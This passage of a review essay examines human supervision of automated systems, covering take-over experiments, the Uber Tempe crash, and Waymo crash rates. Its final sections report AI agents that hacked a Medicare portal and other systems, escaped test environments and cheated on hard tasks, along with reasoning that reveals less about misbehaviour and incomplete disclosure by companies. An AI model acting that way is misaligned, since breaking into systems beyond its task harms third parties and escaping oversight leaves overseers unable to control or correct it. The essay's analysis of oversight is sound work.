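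The review adds a third reason why a critic may fail. People who rarely do a task themselves may lose the skill to take it over. Only nine of the 35 sources that discuss this loss of skill are primary research. Schulte and colleagues also report a strong correlation (r = 0.717) between businesses' adoption of AI and workplace accident rates across EU member states in 2021. The correlation is weak evidence that AI causes accidents, because countries also differ in their industries and in how completely they record injuries.

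### Measures that help the supervisor

Some of the driving experiments translate fairly directly into advice for designers and employers. In the following comparisons, Zhang and colleagues looked only at differences within the same study:

| Condition | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
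| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a second attempt is a good reason to run drills. If a machine fails once a year, its operator will have almost no practice at handling failures unless the employer rehearses them.

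Steimers and Schneider advise deliberately dividing roles between people and the system. The group that pooled the 18 experiments similarly recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

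Another option is to have the person and the system judge independently. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined diagnoses by physicians and AI models for more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. The mixed groups were more accurate than physicians or AI alone, because people and AI make different errors, which can cancel out. A person who sees the system's answer first may lose some independence. Judging independently could suit an inspector checking parts for cracks, but not a worker with two seconds to stop a robot arm.

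There is little evidence on most other measures. Fewer than half of the sources that Schulte and colleagues reviewed propose any way to control the hazards, and almost none of the proposals have been evaluated empirically. An employer who wants to fit a vibrating alarm to a forklift can cite a few experiments with drivers in simulators, but will struggle to find a trial in a warehouse.

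## Accident reports and records of deployed systems

Most experiments last an hour or two, but operators get used to a machine over months, and employers change the work around it. Accident investigators can reconstruct that history, though they only see cases that went wrong.

### Four accidents, three without AI

Steimers and Schneider write that AI systems are already in use in self-driving vehicles, aviation and nuclear power plants. The works they cite for this concern four accidents:

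- In Arizona in 2018, another car swerved into a van from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, and the person at the van's wheel had little chance to prevent the crash.
- On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand with conflicting readings, stalled the aircraft.
- On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots failed to regain control.
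- At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a misleading indicator light hid a stuck valve from the operators, who then cut back the emergency cooling water that the plant had supplied automatically.

Only the Waymo van used machine learning. The controls in the aircraft and the power plant followed rules that engineers had written or wired in. Three of the four accidents therefore do little to show that industry already uses AI, though they are good evidence that people can lose control of automation.

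They also make it hard to call this source of risk AI-specific, as the paper's abstract does. Elsewhere, Steimers and Schneider more carefully describe their list as a mix of new sources and classic ones that take on new aspects with AI. Automation is a classic source, so an assessor can draw on decades of experience from cockpits and control rooms, and should examine human control even if the machine contains no AI.

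A supervisor of a machine learning system has to notice a new kind of failure, in which the system misjudges a situation while every part works. In the aircraft and at the power plant, a valve or a sensor failed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Steimers and Schneider list a newspaper article about the crash among their references. The independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system had been driving for 19 minutes and had reported no fault. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

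| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
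| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman crossing the road as a series of new objects and never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to look out for them.

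The first issue in the paper is how much the operator can learn about the system's behaviour. This operator had a tablet showing the route and the car's movement. The system gave no alert when it detected the emergency, and its only warning came a fifth of a second before impact.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they also made the system wait one second before any emergency braking, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

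The Volvo came with a technical critic, a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber switched this off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car avoided her because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

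The automatic braking would probably have helped more than the warning. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the system was disengaging. In Volvo's simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, so an equally slow response would have been too late. The automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact and required no action from her.

The operator was the human critic, and according to the NTSB, an attentive person in her position would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. This is close to the average take-over times in the driving experiments, so even an attentive operator might have failed. But her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB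 describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails.

Uber had made complacency more likely to go unnoticed. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator now also had to record unusual events on the tablet. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

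The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The case also supports the claim that a human critic can add risk, in a way Steimers and Schneider do not mention. Uber treated the operator as its main protection in an emergency and held back the brakes partly to give her time to act, so her presence helped justify a weaker technical protection. But removing her from the same car would not have made it safer, because the car would still have hit the pedestrian.

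When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept Volvo's protection on, no longer delayed emergency braking, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away. The investigation gives good reasons for each change, but an assessor cannot use it to estimate how much any of them lowers the crash rate. Uber's earlier records would also have been a poor guide, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and other incidents they list in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

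### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Estimating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, had both for Waymo's driverless taxis. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The taxis had 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, or about 1.3 per million miles. This rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and period. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

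Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

The comparison also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers don't. The researchers kept only 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads in which any company's automation was engaged. TechSpot points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the study does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive person. Waymo's cars also drove mostly on slower city streets, where crashes tend to be less severe.

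*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. It found 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. EVwire reports Waymo's updated figures, in which its cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026 with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a difference of 45 crashes. These figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 48. The gap is large, but a few more crashes would change the percentage noticeably. Waymo puts the total distance driven at 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

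These results show that risk does not rise with every degree of automation. Steimers and Schneider do not claim that it does, but a reader could easily infer it from their warning about highly automated systems. Risk may peak in the middle of the scale, where the machine does most of the work but a person must still take over when it fails. IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars tire of the monotony and often trust the technology too much. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of such cars.

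The crash data do not establish a peak, though one is plausible. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they also differ from partly automated cars in their sensors, software and the streets they drive on. Companies also tend to remove the driver only once they consider the system good enough, so the safer systems end up without one. A fair test would compare the same car on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Waymo had another 25 crashes during supervised driving, but IIHS gives mileage only for the driverless cars, so the two rates cannot be compared.

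A workplace machine that runs without a supervisor can be safer than a person doing the same job, provided that it can handle its own emergencies. Waymo needed tens of millions of miles to demonstrate this for its cars, and the maker of a warehouse forklift will rarely have a comparable record.

### Software agents that exceed their task

Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on computers, can act outside the systems where their supervisors expect them to work. In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), it accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government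 systems. The known harm was limited, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that he did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

In July another OpenAI agent reached the open internet during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later admitted that its models had also escaped a test environment. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that left internet access open, and tasks that were impossible or so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating.

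Steimers and Schneider anticipated something like this, though they discuss it under the complexity of the task. They warn that a software agent exploring its surroundings can be as dangerous as a physical robot, or more so, if its developers have not properly disconnected it from the real process. Their first remedy is a supervision function that takes over when it detects a safety risk.

The incidents cast some doubt on the paper's statement that all current systems remain under external rules or control. The agents still count as heteronomous on the paper's definition, because people chose their tasks and the developers could presumably have stopped them if they had noticed in time. But the top degree of the ISO/IEC scale also covers a system that can change its domain of use by itself. An agent that leaves a test environment and enters another organisation's computers comes close to doing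 that, even if it is still pursuing the task it was given. Because human mistakes made the escape possible, the incidents do not prove that the agents belong in the top degree, but an assessor can't rule it out just because people set the task.

They also expose a gap in the paper's account of human control, which deals with control by the system's operator. The Australian officials who could have limited the harm did not operate the agent and did not know about it, so a stop button would not have helped them. OpenAI took months to tell them, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

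Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluation of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Even the developer may therefore be losing information about what its agents are doing. Supervisors who rely on that reasoning to spot an agent exceeding its task will have less warning.

### What companies disclose

Most of the incident accounts come from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. The accounts can show that a particular failure is possible and suggest how it happened, but they can't show how often it happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident or how many failures went unnoticed or unpublished. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour and publishes more of it may also appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

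OpenAI's explanation shows how much disclosure depends on its judgement. The company disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after it began investigating it with Hugging Face. It did not at first publish a separate incident in which its agents hacked a German wiki, because it considered this similar to misbehaviour it had already described, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In the same statement, OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices need to expand. Leaving out repeats is a serious problem for anyone trying to count incidents, because repeats are evidence of how often a type of incident happens.

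The investigators in Tempe could check the operator's account against the tablet's records. She told them that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the records showed that she had not touched it. Few outsiders can check an AI company's account of an agent in this way.

Steimers and Schneider ask manufacturers to monitor products already on the market by studying press reports, specialist literature and accident data. This works only if incidents become public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has signed a voluntary EU code that allows five days to report cybersecurity incidents and fifteen to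 report serious harm. It has filed a report on the wiki incident, but the European Commission will not confirm when the report arrived, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.
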